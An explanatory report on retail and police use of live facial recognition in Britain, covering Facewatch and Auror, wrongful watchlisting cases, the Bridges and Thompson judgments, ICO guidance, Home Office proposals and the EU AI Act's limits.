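The figure would mean more if Sainsbury's also reported how many known offenders return to stores without facial recognition. Some people steal once and never come back. Others may return without the cameras recognising them, and if Sainsbury's relies on the system to detect returns, it would count each miss as a success. People who stay away may steal from another shop instead. Sainsbury's could resolve most of these doubts by comparing recorded thefts and assaults in the stores that get the system this year with those in similar stores that get it later.

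### Why the Privacy Commissioner accepted the trial

In June 2025 Webster found that the Foodstuffs trial had complied with New Zealand's Privacy Act. He considered the intrusion on privacy high, because the cameras recorded every visitor's face, but thought the safeguards had reduced it to an acceptable level. He also accepted that the technology had reduced harmful behaviour, especially serious violence.

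The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025), a summary of the findings, still advises "a degree of caution" about the results, mainly because of possible bias against Māori and Pacific people. Sagen questions how independent the judgement was, because Foodstuffs paid Scarlatti and the Commissioner's office had proposed the trial and advised on its safeguards. Those links are a reason to seek the underlying data, but the office's involvement also explains why this trial produced usable figures when other retailers have published so few.

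The finding applies only to the system as Foodstuffs ran it during the trial. Warner, in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, quotes the office's warning that the finding was "not a green light" for other retailers. A shop that shared its list, enrolled petty thieves or let one guard act alone on an alert could not rely on the finding.

Webster also expected Foodstuffs to monitor whether skin tone affected accuracy and how staff responded to alerts. The August 2026 assessment raises the threshold again, to 93 per cent, and keeps the separate lists and the two-person check. It provides for regular reviews of performance data, but contains no new counts of alerts or misidentifications and no results by skin tone.

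## Who is put on a list and what follows an alert

Accuracy figures for live facial recognition measure only how well the software compares two faces. People decide whom to put on the watchlist and what to do after an alert. A mistake in either decision can lead shop staff to throw out an innocent customer, or police officers to stop an innocent pedestrian, even if the software works perfectly.

The table compares the two chains of decision in Britain, using Facewatch as the example for shops.

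| Step | Police deployment | Shop using Facewatch |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes an entry | Police, within categories that a senior officer has approved | Staff of any subscribing shop |
| On what evidence | A court warrant, suspicion of an offence or another permitted reason | A witness statement and reasonable grounds for suspicion |
| Who reviews it | The force, before each deployment | Facewatch, when the shop reports the incident |
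| When it expires | After the deployment | Up to one or two years after the last recorded incident |
| Who checks an alert | An officer | Facewatch's second algorithm or an analyst, then shop staff |
| What may follow | A conversation, and an arrest if there are other grounds | Anything from no action to an order to leave |
| How an error comes to light | Usually through an identity check on the spot | Usually through a complaint |
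| How the person gets redress | An explanation at the time, then a complaint to the force | An email to Facewatch or the retailer, with proof of identity |

### Getting onto the list

The College of Policing allows police watchlists to include wanted criminals, missing people at risk of harm, and people whose bail conditions or court orders ban them from the place where the cameras are used. In exceptional cases, a force may list a victim, a witness or a close associate of a wanted person if it gives a written reason. One of the College's examples is a person who probably saw a gang stabbing that CCTV didn't capture clearly.

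Police can list someone on suspicion of an offence, so a police list, like a shop's, can include people whom no court has convicted. The two differ more in who forms the suspicion and how often anyone reviews it. For a police list, a senior officer called the authorising officer approves the criteria, and the force must check before each deployment that every image is still necessary and proportionate. The force must also record whether the list includes anyone believed to be under 18.

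A Facewatch listing normally starts with a shop employee's witness statement, which Facewatch reviews. The company estimates ages with software and generally doesn't list people who appear to be under 18, or 80 and over, unless their recorded behaviour threatens someone's safety. *Facial Recognition in Shops* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog essay on the British cases, points out that nobody has to report the incident to the police. Facewatch's reviewers can reject a poorly supported report, but they will find it much harder to spot a convincing report about the wrong person, because their evidence comes from the shop that made the accusation.

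Facewatch removes an incident from a person's record if they are found not guilty, if it is found that no crime took place, or if proceedings end. A shopper whom the store never reported to the police can't obtain any of these outcomes, so they have to persuade Facewatch or the shop to remove the incident.

Facewatch informs people through signs at shop entrances and its online privacy notice, and doesn't contact those it lists. The police don't normally tell wanted people that they are on a list either. Someone listed by mistake may therefore learn of it only when an officer or shop employee approaches them.

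Official lists can also stay wrong for a long time. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) describes a watchlist system that did not use facial recognition. When the Home Office introduced it in October 2024, border staff had no dedicated way to report inaccurate records. In the first ten days, they sent 87 correction requests to a team that could no longer make the corrections. The Home Office took a year to introduce even a temporary reporting system, during which inaccurate records led officers to detain people wrongly for extra checks. A police force that makes a new watchlist for each deployment could copy the same mistake from its records every time.

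### What an alert tells a shop

Many Facewatch alerts concern incidents that the staff receiving them never saw. Asian Trader's *Facewatch to launch UK-first real-time police alert capability* quotes Nick Fisher, the company's chief executive, as saying that retailers who run their own lists miss "more than half of all alerts" because those alerts come from incidents in other stores. After the ICO investigated Facewatch, the company began sharing information about fewer offenders, an ICO official told the New York Times, according to Biometric Update's *Missing the mark on messaging about retail facial recognition use sparks backlash*.

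Each Facewatch alert includes pictures of the listed person, a similarity percentage, the type of offence and any warning, such as a history of violence. Only the shop that reported the incident can open the full report. Staff at other shops can therefore judge whether the faces match, but have almost no way to tell whether the accusation is true.

If the faces don't match, the employee can click "no match", which immediately removes the alert from the shop's view. Facewatch keeps alerts for seven days so its analysts can review them. The company could use these clicks to publish how often shops reject its alerts. That figure would be useful, but it would leave out false alerts that employees accepted.

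### Why the police record catches more mistakes

A police officer who accepts a false alert will usually discover the mistake within minutes, because the officer asks who the person is and a bank card or a check of police records normally settles whether they are on the list. Devon and Cornwall Police promise to tell people why officers chose to speak to them and to give them a leaflet with contact details. The mistake can still be serious for the person, as it was for Shaun Thompson, whose stop after a false match led to a High Court case. But the mistake leaves a record, so the force can count how often it happens.

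Shop staff who accept a false alert may tell the customer to leave without learning the customer's identity. Offering identification may not help, because Facewatch's entries include a name only if someone knows it. Without a name to compare, a driving licence can't prove that the customer is not the person in the photograph.

The way alerts are followed up can greatly affect the accuracy record. In an invented example, a system raises 1,000 alerts, of which 50 are false. If the police identified everyone, they would record 50 errors and an alert precision of 95 per cent. In a shop, staff might notice and reject 30 of the false alerts, then tell the other 20 people to leave. If only one of the 20 complained successfully, the shop would know of one mistake among the 970 alerts it accepted. It could truthfully report that 99.9 per cent of them had no known error, although about 2 per cent were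 wrong. A low count of errors in a shop is therefore much weaker evidence of accuracy than the same count from the police.

The police record has gaps too, because officers don't identify everyone who triggers an alert, and neither record counts people who should not have been on the list. If the software recognises a wrongly listed man, the alert is a correct match, and it raises the system's measured precision. Let *w* be the share of entries that accuse an innocent person. If those people trigger alerts as often as everyone else on the list, then:

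share of alerts that point at someone who did what the entry alleges = alert precision × (1 − *w*)

If Facewatch's claim of 99.98 per cent accuracy means that only 1 alert in 5,000 is a false match, and if 1 entry in 100 on the list is wrong, then of 50,000 alerts in a month, about ten would be false matches and about 500 would concern people listed by mistake. Nobody outside the company knows the real share of wrong entries. This estimate may also be too low, since thieves who know that a shop has banned them may stay away, while innocent people have no reason to. More accurate software would not help people listed by mistake, because it would recognise them more reliably.

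### Three ways to accuse the wrong customer

The British cases involve three different failures, although they may feel identical to the customer.

In May 2024, facial recognition software at a Home Bargains store mistook a 19-year-old woman, whom Big Brother Watch calls Sara, for a shoplifter. She had gone in to buy chocolate, and the alert came within a minute, according to SmarterArticles. Staff searched her bag and threw her out, and she was barred from other shops that used the software.

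**Staff approached the wrong customer after a correct match.** Warren Rajah was shopping at a Sainsbury's in Elephant and Castle, south London, when three staff came up to him. One looked back and forth between a phone and his face, then nodded to the others. They took his shopping and told him to leave. Sainsbury's later said the alert had been about somebody else. To find out whether he was on the list, Rajah had to send Facewatch his passport and a photograph of his face. Sainsbury's apologised and offered him a £75 voucher.

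Facial recognition can correctly match someone who was wrongly put on a list. In April 2025, staff at a B&M store in Cardiff accused Byron Long, 66, of having stolen £75 worth of goods on an earlier visit. CCTV showed that he had paid for a £7 packet of cat treats. Biometric Update reported that staff told him the footage was due for deletion in three days, and Long said he could not have proved his innocence without it. The company removed his data, and he turned down a £25 voucher.

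In February 2026, staff at a Home Bargains told Ian Clayton, a 67-year-old retired health and safety professional, to put everything down and leave because the facial recognition system had identified him as a shoplifter. He rang the number on the Facewatch poster and heard a recorded instruction to send an email. He had to make a subject access request, a legal demand for the data an organisation holds about a person, to learn that someone had wrongly linked him to a shoplifting incident.

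A 64-year-old woman was wrongly put on a facial recognition watchlist after Home Bargains accused her of stealing less than £1 worth of paracetamol, according to Big Brother Watch's *My mum is "scared to go shopping alone"* (2025). Her case also raises the question of whether such a small theft would justify a listing even if the accusation were true.

More of these cases involve wrong listings than false matches, but that doesn't show wrong listings are more common. A wrongly listed person can get written proof of the entry through an access request. Someone the software mistook for another person has no entry to find, and Facewatch may have deleted the alert within a week. The public also depends on the companies to say which failure occurred. In Rajah's case, only Sainsbury's and Facewatch could see whether the alert had been about another man.

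By spring 2026, Big Brother Watch had heard from 21 people who were wrongly listed or matched with someone else. Facewatch sends more than 500,000 alerts a year, but these two figures cannot give an error rate, because the 21 are only those who realised that facial recognition was involved and found a campaign group that could help them. More cases have followed. TechRadar's *'Shaking from head to toe'* describes how staff at a Budgens accused a woman of stealing "loads of meat" the week before, though she and her husband had not visited the shop for months.

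### Does "human error" answer the objection?

Sainsbury's said that Rajah's case "was not an issue with the facial recognition technology", and Facewatch also blamed staff in the store. Facewatch and B&M each described Long's case as human error.

If the companies' accounts are right, the software worked correctly both times, so these two cases don't prove that the algorithm is inaccurate. A guard relying on memory might also have picked out Long or Rajah.

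The reply is much weaker as a defence of the whole system, because Facewatch relies on people to make that system acceptable. Its accuracy claim includes a human check, and its privacy notice says customers' rights over automated decisions don't apply because there is "meaningful human involvement". If human judgement is part of the system, human mistakes should count as the system's mistakes.

In Long's and Clayton's cases, the human error may not have been the shop's alone. Facewatch promises to review every incident before it lists anyone, so either its reviewers accepted inadequate evidence or the evidence looked adequate and was wrong. Either is a problem for a list that relies on this review. The shared list also spreads the mistake to other stores. Facial recognition may also lead staff to accuse more innocent people than they otherwise would, as the evaluator of the New Zealand supermarket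 trial suspected.

Each failure also needs a different remedy. A higher threshold might have protected Sara, but it would not have helped the others. A rule that two employees must agree before anyone approaches a customer, like the one in New Zealand, might have protected Rajah. Long and Clayton needed someone to check the accusation properly before listing them, or to tell them about it while the CCTV footage still existed.

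Blaming staff also leaves the customer unsure whom to hold responsible. Facewatch advertises that it takes legal responsibility for the data, but it leaves shops to decide what to do after an alert. A customer with a complaint about both the data and the shop's response may have to deal with two companies, each of which can blame the other.

### Facewatch alerts sent to the police

Facewatch announced on 30 June 2026 that it would alert the police when "the most serious offenders" entered a shop. Fisher said the warning would arrive within four seconds on average. According to SmarterArticles, the company began testing a wider platform, Facewatch Live, on 23 October. The platform compiles shops' incident reports, footage and witness statements into case files for the police. Facewatch declined to say which forces were taking part.

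The safeguards on police watchlists mostly don't apply to private ones. A force needs its authorising officer's permission to put a private company's picture on its watchlist. An alert from Facewatch seems not to need that permission, because the person is on the company's list and not the force's. The company's list also isn't made new for each operation, and the cameras in shops don't stop after a few hours.

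Facewatch says a person verifies each match before an alert goes to a retailer, but it is also unclear how careful this check is. Comparing two unfamiliar faces properly in under four seconds would be difficult, so either the check is very quick or the four seconds begin after it.

Officers can still check a customer's identity if they arrive before the person leaves. These checks could improve the accuracy record, because officers would find out who some of the matched people were. Others would benefit only if Facewatch and the police shared and published the results. But a false match could have worse consequences than it does now, because officers would arrive expecting a dangerous offender.

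Officers would also need a reason to act. Charlie Whelton of Liberty pointed out that entering a shop is not illegal, even for someone staff have caught stealing there before. An alert may help the police find a person they already want to arrest, but otherwise they mainly learn where someone is shopping.

Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, objects that people could have their pictures sent to the police with "no opportunity to defend" themselves. In Big Brother Watch's *Surveillance firm Facewatch can send your photo directly to police* (2026), she also warns that officers might search thousands of shop photographs for a match to poor CCTV images. Such a retrospective search would make everyone on the shops' list a possible suspect in unrelated crimes. Privacy International's *Authorities Must Act on Police Face Surveillance Network by the Backdoor* raised a similar concern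 about an earlier Facewatch plan to share its system with the police.

### Tesco and Auror

Tesco, Britain's largest supermarket chain, plans to extend Auror, a crime-reporting platform, to all of its roughly 3,000 British stores, as Jucan (2026) reported in *Unul dintre cele mai mari lanțuri de supermarketuri din lume*. The plan includes retrospective rather than live facial recognition, according to Big Brother Watch's *Tesco to use non-live facial recognition in over 3,000 shops* (2026).

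Tesco first tried Auror's retail crime reporting platform for ten weeks in 40 stores in Nottinghamshire and Leicestershire, in a trial that Auror announced for January 2026. According to Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Tesco preps ten week trial of Auror retail crime reporting platform*, trained staff at a security centre in Daventry would review footage of thefts and serious incidents. Where necessary, they could run a still image through facial recognition as part of an investigation.

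The search starts with a picture from a particular incident, so it is targeted in a way that Facewatch's scanning is not. Employees are not alerted to go after a customer at the door. A false match could still link an innocent person to someone else's thefts, and the innocent person might not find out for months. A police investigator and then a court would test the evidence if the case led to a prosecution, but no outsider would have to check the match if Tesco used it only to ban someone.

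Fortune (2023) reported that retailers including Tesco helped pay for the police to run such searches under an earlier scheme, Project Pegasus. With Auror, a retailer's own staff can run the searches and pass on the results. The College of Policing's *Auror* describes the aim as court-standard evidence from the first report and more charges for shop theft.

Police safeguards don't automatically apply when officers use a shop system such as Auror. Metropolitan Police staff used the platform from March 2023 to September 2024 without the force's approval, according to *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak* (Muncaster, 2026). They had 375 active accounts, and in nine months of 2024 they uploaded personal information about 179 people, three of them under 18. One officer added the full names of suspects recognised in a retailer's CCTV images. The ICO found that the force had unlawfully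 processed personal information and had not assessed the risks beforehand. The ICO issued a reprimand and an enforcement notice in October 2026.

*Free to use, never approved* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the force said its officers had used the platform "in good faith" and that retailers had encouraged them to join. Both points are believable, and they make the case more worrying because officers bypassed the force's controls without intending to. A free account was the easiest way to get footage.

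In July 2026 Auror added a live facial recognition tool that alerts staff to "high-harm offenders", and each retailer controls its own watchlist, according to *Auror launches facial recognition tool in UK stores* (Tarre, 2026). Tesco's announced plan covers only retrospective searches, but a retailer that already uses Auror's platform would have less to install if it later wanted live alerts.

### A private camera network in New Orleans

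In New Orleans, a private live system sent alerts to the police before Facewatch proposed to do so in Britain. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that Project NOLA, a non-profit group, ran facial recognition cameras around the city and sent matches directly to officers' phones. The cameras covered public streets, so they scanned people who had not chosen to enter a shop.

City rules allowed the police to use facial recognition to look for specific suspects in violent crimes, and trained examiners were supposed to review possible matches. The automatic alerts reached officers without that review. Officers could still check a person's identity after stopping them, but the private group's match had already caused the stop. The police superintendent paused the alerts in April 2025 while the department examined whether they complied with city rules.

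## British law on police and shop use

Parliament has not passed an Act about live facial recognition, so police forces and shops rely on different, more general laws. Data protection law covers the whole United Kingdom, but the two leading court judgments come from England and Wales and concern the police.

### Two legal routes

The police need a legal power to use live facial recognition, and they rely on their common law duty to prevent and detect crime. Holgate and Farbey explain that this duty lets officers make reasonable use of anyone's photograph, including photographs of people they don't suspect. "Intrusive methods", such as entering a home or taking a DNA swab, need a specific power from Parliament. The High Court decided in 2019 that scanning faces is not intrusive in this physical sense, and the claimants in later hearings did not dispute this.

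A police force must also respect the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Courts first decide whether an interference with that right is "in accordance with the law", which requires published rules clear enough to stop officers from using the power arbitrarily. If it is, the court can then consider whether the interference is proportionate, meaning whether the benefit justifies the intrusion.

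Police use of facial recognition must also comply with data protection law. The ICO's formal opinion *The use of live facial recognition technology by law enforcement* (2019) classes every scan as "sensitive processing", even if the system finds no match and deletes the data at once. Under Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018, the scanning must be "strictly necessary" for law enforcement. The force must also meet a condition listed in the Act and have a document that explains how it complies and how long it keeps the data.

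A shop needs no special power to put a camera in its own doorway, and the Human Rights Act does not bind it as it binds the police. The main limits on its use of facial recognition come from the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR). According to the ICO's *The use of live facial recognition technology in public places* (2021), an opinion on use outside law enforcement, a shop needs a lawful basis for using personal data, such as a legitimate interest that customers' interests don't override. It also needs an exception to the general ban on using biometric data to identify people.

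Explicit consent is unlikely to qualify as that exception when a camera scans everyone who enters. Every organisation the ICO had encountered by 2021 relied instead on "substantial public interest", which for a shop usually means preventing or detecting unlawful acts.

The scanning must also be "reasonably necessary", which the ICO defines as more than desirable but less than indispensable. A shop has to show that the system works, that less intrusive measures could not reasonably achieve the same result, and that its aim is important enough to justify scanning every customer. It should not use the technology simply because it saves money.

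| | Police | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Common law duty to prevent and detect crime | No special power needed |
| Human Rights Act | Binds the force | Does not bind the shop directly |
| Data protection law | Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 | UK GDPR and Part 2 of the same Act |
| How necessary scanning must be | Strictly necessary for law enforcement | Reasonably necessary for the shop's purpose |
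| Equality law | A ban on discrimination, and a duty to consider equality in advance | A ban on discrimination |

The police formally face a stricter test of necessity than shops do. A shop may still find its own test hard to pass, because it can often try guards, locked cabinets or ordinary CCTV first. A force looking for thousands of wanted people across a city has fewer alternatives.

### *Bridges* and the missing rules

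In 2020, Ed Bridges won the first major case on police use of facial recognition. South Wales Police had scanned his face although he was not on a watchlist. The Court of Appeal treated live facial recognition as more intrusive than storing photographs but less intrusive than keeping fingerprints and DNA samples. More intrusive powers need more precise rules. Live facial recognition needed more precise rules than ordinary photography because it was new and automatically processed sensitive data about large numbers of people, nearly all of no interest to the police.

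South Wales Police's rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras. Officers could list people suspected of an offence or wanted on a warrant, which the court considered clear enough. But they could also list "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anyone. The force's documents contained no criteria for choosing a location. The court also found that the force had breached its equality duty because it had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

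Bridges lost on proportionality. The court considered the effect on him negligible and held that the same effect on many other people did not give it more weight. This ruling is a serious obstacle for campaigners whose main argument is that the police scan millions of faces. Under London's current policy, which is stricter, a deployment is less likely to be proportionate the more people it affects.

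Bridges's lawyers also argued that the police should need a reasonable suspicion, or a real probability, that people they were looking for would be at the location, and that watchlists should include only "serious criminals at large". Neither the High Court nor the Court of Appeal thought the law required these limits. A British force can therefore lawfully scan a street without a specific reason to expect anyone on its list to be there.

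### Shaun Thompson's stop

On 23 February 2024, police stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker who volunteers with young people at risk of violence, after facial recognition cameras near London Bridge matched him to his brother. The brother was suspected of causing grievous bodily harm to Thompson and was wanted for breaching his bail in that case.

The officers questioned Thompson and made him prove his identity even though they doubted that he was the man on the watchlist. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. He eventually satisfied them with a picture of his passport on his phone. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight support the appeal* reports that the stop lasted more than 20 minutes and that officers checked him for scars and tattoos. The officers' doubts did not end the stop, although the police present the officer's judgement as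 the main protection against a false alert.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch began their case in May 2024. In June the Metropolitan Police asked to pause the case while they reviewed their policy, and accepted that parts of the policy were unclear. They published a new policy in September. Thompson then accepted a settlement and withdrew his claim about the old policy, so the court never decided whether his stop was lawful. Its judgment of April 2026 concerns only the new policy.

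Big Brother Watch credits the case with narrowing London's watchlists, because the new policy dropped broad categories such as "victims" and "associates" of people on the list. Victims of serious crime can still go on a list, but only if specific intelligence suggests they are likely to be at the location.

### What London's policy allows

The policy permits three uses, and the link between the list and the place is much closer in some than in others.

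| Permitted use | Where the cameras may go | Reason to expect someone on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Hotspots for crime or missing people | At the hotspot, or on access routes within about 300 metres | Not required for crime hotspots; missing people must be likely to be in the area |
| Protecting events and critical infrastructure | Within about 300 metres, or near the closest transport access points | Not required, but an event needs intelligence of a likely threat to public safety |
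| Specific intelligence | Where the intelligence places the person | Required: the person must be likely to be there |

The watchlist for a crime hotspot can include people wanted by the courts or suspected of a serious crime. It can also include people under certain court orders and people whom the local police suspect of the kinds of offence common there. These offences can range from theft and criminal damage to terrorism and immigration offences.

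To find hotspots, the force divides London into hexagons 400 metres across. It scores each one by the number of crimes over three years, how harmful they were and how many days they happened on, and takes neighbouring hexagons into account. Under the policy, an area qualifies if its crime rate, or the rate at which its crime is rising, is in the top quarter for the local command area. On that wording, between a quarter and a half of London's hexagons could qualify, depending on how many meet both tests.

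The access routes add to the area where the policy permits cameras. If the force measures the 300 metres from the edge of a hexagon, the zone around an isolated hotspot is about seven times as large as the hotspot. Big Brother Watch says the policy permits cameras across "the vast majority of the city". That is plausible given the size of these zones, although the cameras have to be on routes to the hotspot and many of the zones would overlap.

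### Why the court accepted the policy

The claimants argued that a policy this broad left too much to individual officers. Holgate and Farbey replied that breadth alone does not make a power arbitrary. They asked whether rules governed officers' decisions or officers could decide on a whim. The court refused to admit the claimants' expert reports on how much of London the policy covered, because they did not help answer that question, according to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026).

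The judges contrasted the policy with an old stop-and-search power that the European Court of Human Rights had rejected in 2010. That power let a police officer stop someone on a "hunch". A London officer who wants to use live facial recognition must apply in writing, fit the deployment into one of the three permitted uses and provide assessments of its effects on privacy, equality and the local community. A separate authorising officer must refuse if the deployment is disproportionate or a less intrusive method would work. A commander can stop the deployment at any time.

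The claimants objected most strongly to a phrase that lets the force identify hotspots from "operational experience". The court interpreted this as the evidence-based knowledge of the force as a whole, used alongside crime data, rather than one officer's instinct. It also rejected the claim that the force could choose any crowded place. The number of people passing is not one of the criteria, and many busy places are not crime hotspots.

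A policy can therefore allow cameras in much of a city and still pass this test, as long as published criteria determine where they go. In *Bridges*, the force had no such criteria. The court also held that the technology had not become materially more intrusive since that case.

### Questions the court left open

The claimants did not ask the court to decide whether the policy, or any deployment under it, was proportionate, and they did not claim a breach of the equality duty. The court heard unchallenged evidence that the National Physical Laboratory had found no statistically significant racial differences in the software's errors, so the judgment is not an independent finding that the software is unbiased. The laboratory's own tests found clear racial differences at lower thresholds.

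Page, writing on the media law blog Inforrm, points out that the force may have used the same watchlist at two different places. The court accepted this might have happened but considered it a question about how officers applied the policy, which was outside the case. Reuse matters a great deal for whether the list is targeted, because the force is supposed to consider whether each person's inclusion is necessary for each deployment.

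The judges also declined to consider permanent cameras, such as those in Croydon, because that would involve "speculation" about future uses. The force plans to install more, so another court may soon have to consider them.

Thompson intends to appeal, and Big Brother Watch is raising money to support him. By early December 2026 there was no public report that a court had granted permission, so the High Court's decision stands.

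### Whether the judgments help a shop

Both judgments apply rules for public bodies, so neither makes a shop's system lawful. The court upheld London's policy because of its published criteria and chain of command, which a retailer doesn't gain by buying similar software.

*Bridges* could still help a shop indirectly, because the ICO based its tests for private organisations partly on the human rights proportionality test used in that case. A shop that immediately deletes the templates of unmatched customers can argue, as Facewatch does, that scanning hardly affects them. But the Court of Appeal approved of a system in which nobody could see an unmatched person's data, while Facewatch keeps pictures of unmatched customers. The court also weighed the intrusion against police work, and a court might give less weight to preventing petty theft. In 2021, after *Bridges*, the ICO warned that indiscriminate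 scanning outside law enforcement could be "a significant privacy intrusion".

*Thompson and Carlo* is even less help to a shop. A shop has to show that scanning its customers is proportionate, and proportionality is one of the questions the claimants did not raise.

The reasoning about lists in *Bridges* could count against some retailers. If a court applied it to a shop's watchlist, a category such as "troublemakers" would look a lot like the vague category rejected in that case. A retailer that listed only people with documented assaults or repeated thefts would have a stronger case.

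### The Information Commissioner's positions

The ICO published its opinion on police use in October 2019, shortly after the High Court initially ruled in favour of South Wales Police. The ICO did not regard that ruling as a "blanket authorisation" and asked forces to meet higher standards than the court had set, especially by explaining in more detail why scanning a crowd was strictly necessary. It also called for a binding code of practice on police use.

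The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) set a "high bar" in its 2021 opinion for organisations other than the police. Elizabeth Denham (2021), then the Information Commissioner, wrote in *Information Commissioner's Opinion addresses privacy concerns* that she was "deeply concerned" about the technology's potential. The ICO had completed six investigations into organisations that had used facial recognition in public places or planned to. It found that they often paid too little attention to whether the scanning was necessary and fair, and did not tell the public enough. None of the six was still using the technology, and the ICO closed the cases without further action.

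Under the opinion, a system doesn't have to be perfectly accurate, but it must be more accurate the more harm a false match could do. The ICO expects an organisation to justify its threshold based on its own purpose and the possible consequences, and to monitor errors once the system is running. A shop is unlikely to meet these expectations by quoting a police force's false alert rate.

In March 2023 the ICO finished investigating Facewatch. It accepted that preventing and detecting crime was a legitimate purpose and took no further action because the company had improved its service, according to Biometric Update's *Facewatch facial recognition declared compliant with UK data protection law*. Biometric Update also reported that Facewatch presented the outcome as an endorsement and that Big Brother Watch disputed its account. The improvements suggest that the ICO had not been satisfied with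 the original service. A decision about the supplier also could not establish that scanning was necessary in each customer's shop.

The police have had closer checks. In its February 2026 *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework*, the ICO reported that it was auditing forces that use facial recognition and would publish the results. It had already published an audit of the South Wales and Gwent forces.

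For shops, the ICO has recently concentrated on advice. In July 2026 it published guidance for small retailers, *Using personal information to protect your business from crime*, and acknowledged in *How data protection law can help protect businesses from crime* (2026) that some of them feel the law is not on their side. The guidance says retailers can use facial recognition but still holds them to a high standard, because the system scans everyone and not just suspects. A retailer must consider alternatives, assess the risk of identifying the wrong person and decide case by case whether to add someone to the watchlist.

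The guidance is less strict about ordinary warnings between staff. In one example, a shopkeeper bars a violent customer and puts a picture behind the counter, where only staff can see it. She plans to review it after a set time, such as three months. The three months is only an example, but a retailer whose entries last a year or more, as Facewatch's can, should be able to explain why.

For these ordinary warnings, the guidance suggests a lawful basis called "recognised legitimate interest", which Parliament introduced in 2025. A business that uses it doesn't have to weigh its interests against the individual's. For facial recognition, the guidance tells retailers only to find an appropriate basis. Even if a shop could use recognised legitimate interest, it would still need a separate justification for processing biometric data.

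The ICO's current guidance, *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) and surveillance*, warns that scanning large numbers of people to identify only a few may be harder to justify. If people on a shop's watchlist rarely visit, the shop may therefore have a legal problem as well as low alert precision.

### The plans of 4 November 2026

The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) proposes new rules, but it includes no draft law and no date for one, so the existing rules continue to apply.

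| | Current position | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to expect a wanted person | Not required at crime hotspots | Officers must believe that wanted people could be in the area |
| Oversight of the police | The ICO, other commissioners and the courts | A new watchdog, which could seek a court injunction against a force in extreme cases |
| Testing for bias | Forces must consider it under equality and data protection law | Independent testing of any such technology used by law enforcement |
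| Detailed rules for the police | National guidance and each force's policy | A legal code of practice |
| Detailed rules for shops | UK GDPR and ICO guidance | A separate legal code for the private sector |

The first proposal could bring police use closer to a targeted search, depending on its wording. The Home Office says police use must be "intelligence led", meaning that officers use the technology only when they believe wanted people "could be present". With about 17,000 or more people on a typical London watchlist, officers could say that about almost any busy street. For deployments based on specific intelligence, London's policy already requires that a listed person is *likely* to be there. If Parliament applied that requirement to every deployment, it would rule out many of the current ones at crime hotspots.

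Big Brother Watch wants the police to use facial recognition only in the most serious cases. Before the announcement, it welcomed the promise of legislation but called it "alarming" that the government also planned a fivefold increase in the technology. It also asked the Metropolitan Police to stop using live facial recognition until Parliament had legislated, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

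The government has not agreed to a pause, and it is spending £11 million to triple the number of vans. The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, responded to concerns about the technology by calling it the biggest breakthrough in catching criminals since DNA matching. She said clear laws would ensure its use was "fair, safe and proportionate". The Home Office points to strong public support in its consultation, though it acknowledges that responses showed a need for stronger safeguards.

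These replies don't answer Liberty's demand for independent permission before a deployment. The proposed watchdog could take a force to court for breaking the rules, but the announcement does not give it a role in approving each use. The announcement also does not limit the technology to serious crimes.

The ICO supports clearer rules for the police but had warned the Home Office that a second regulator might interpret the same principles differently. It preferred detailed requirements in the legislation itself, so that every regulator would work from the same rules. If the government chose a code instead, the ICO wanted a legal right to be consulted and a vote in Parliament on the code, but the announcement promises neither.

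The private-sector code is the least developed part of the plan. The ICO had cautioned that extending police-style oversight to other organisations would need more policy work, wider consultation and fuller parliamentary debate. The Home Office says only that the code will make sure businesses, including shops, use facial recognition responsibly and in a way that complements law enforcement. It has not said who would enforce the code or whether the code would limit shared watchlists.

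The government has not said whether shops would need independent tests for bias, which it has promised only for technology used by law enforcement. That may or may not include a private system that sends alerts to the police, as Facewatch plans to do.

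## European law on police and private use

The European Union has two main laws on live facial recognition in public places. The AI Act bans most live use by the police, while the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), on which the UK GDPR is based, limits how shops can use it. Britain left the EU before the AI Act passed, so the Act doesn't bind British police.

### The ban on live police use

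The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) treats live facial recognition as a form of "remote biometric identification". This means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a database. Comparing a traveller's face with the photograph in their own passport doesn't count, because it only confirms that they are who they claim to be.

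Article 5 of the Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in full, bans the real-time use of these systems for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025. It has exceptions for use that is strictly necessary for:

- finding specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or finding missing people
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
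- locating or identifying someone suspected of a listed crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

The listed crimes include murder, rape, drug trafficking and armed robbery, but not theft.

The Act's opening paragraphs, called recitals, give the lawmakers' reasons. According to *Recital 32*, live identification can affect the private lives of much of the population, make people feel constantly watched and discourage them from joining protests, and technical errors can lead to discrimination. Most of these concerns also apply when a supermarket chain uses live identification, though the one about protests is less relevant there.

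The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* are not binding, but they show how narrowly the Commission reads the exceptions. Under the guidelines, police may not use live facial recognition to identify a shoplifter. They also may not compare everyone entering a city festival with a watchlist of people wanted for drug trafficking and sexual offences. Drug trafficking is a listed crime, but the Commission says police may not scan a crowd "in the hope of finding wanted criminals and taking them off the streets". They might be allowed to scan the same festival for one wanted trafficker if they had his photograph and reason to believe he would be there.

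London's deployments at crime hotspots, with lists of around 17,000 people, closely resemble the version that the Commission rejects.

### What the Act means by "targeted"

Even for a permitted purpose, police may use a live system only "to confirm the identity of the specifically targeted individual". They must also limit the period, area and group of people covered by the search to what is strictly necessary. In the Commission's example of a kidnapped child, police who have concrete indications that the kidnapper will move the child by car must still define where and for how long they will search. General concerns about crime or overcrowding do not justify scanning a street.

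"Targeted" therefore applies to the list, the place and the time together, which is much stricter than the way British police use the word.

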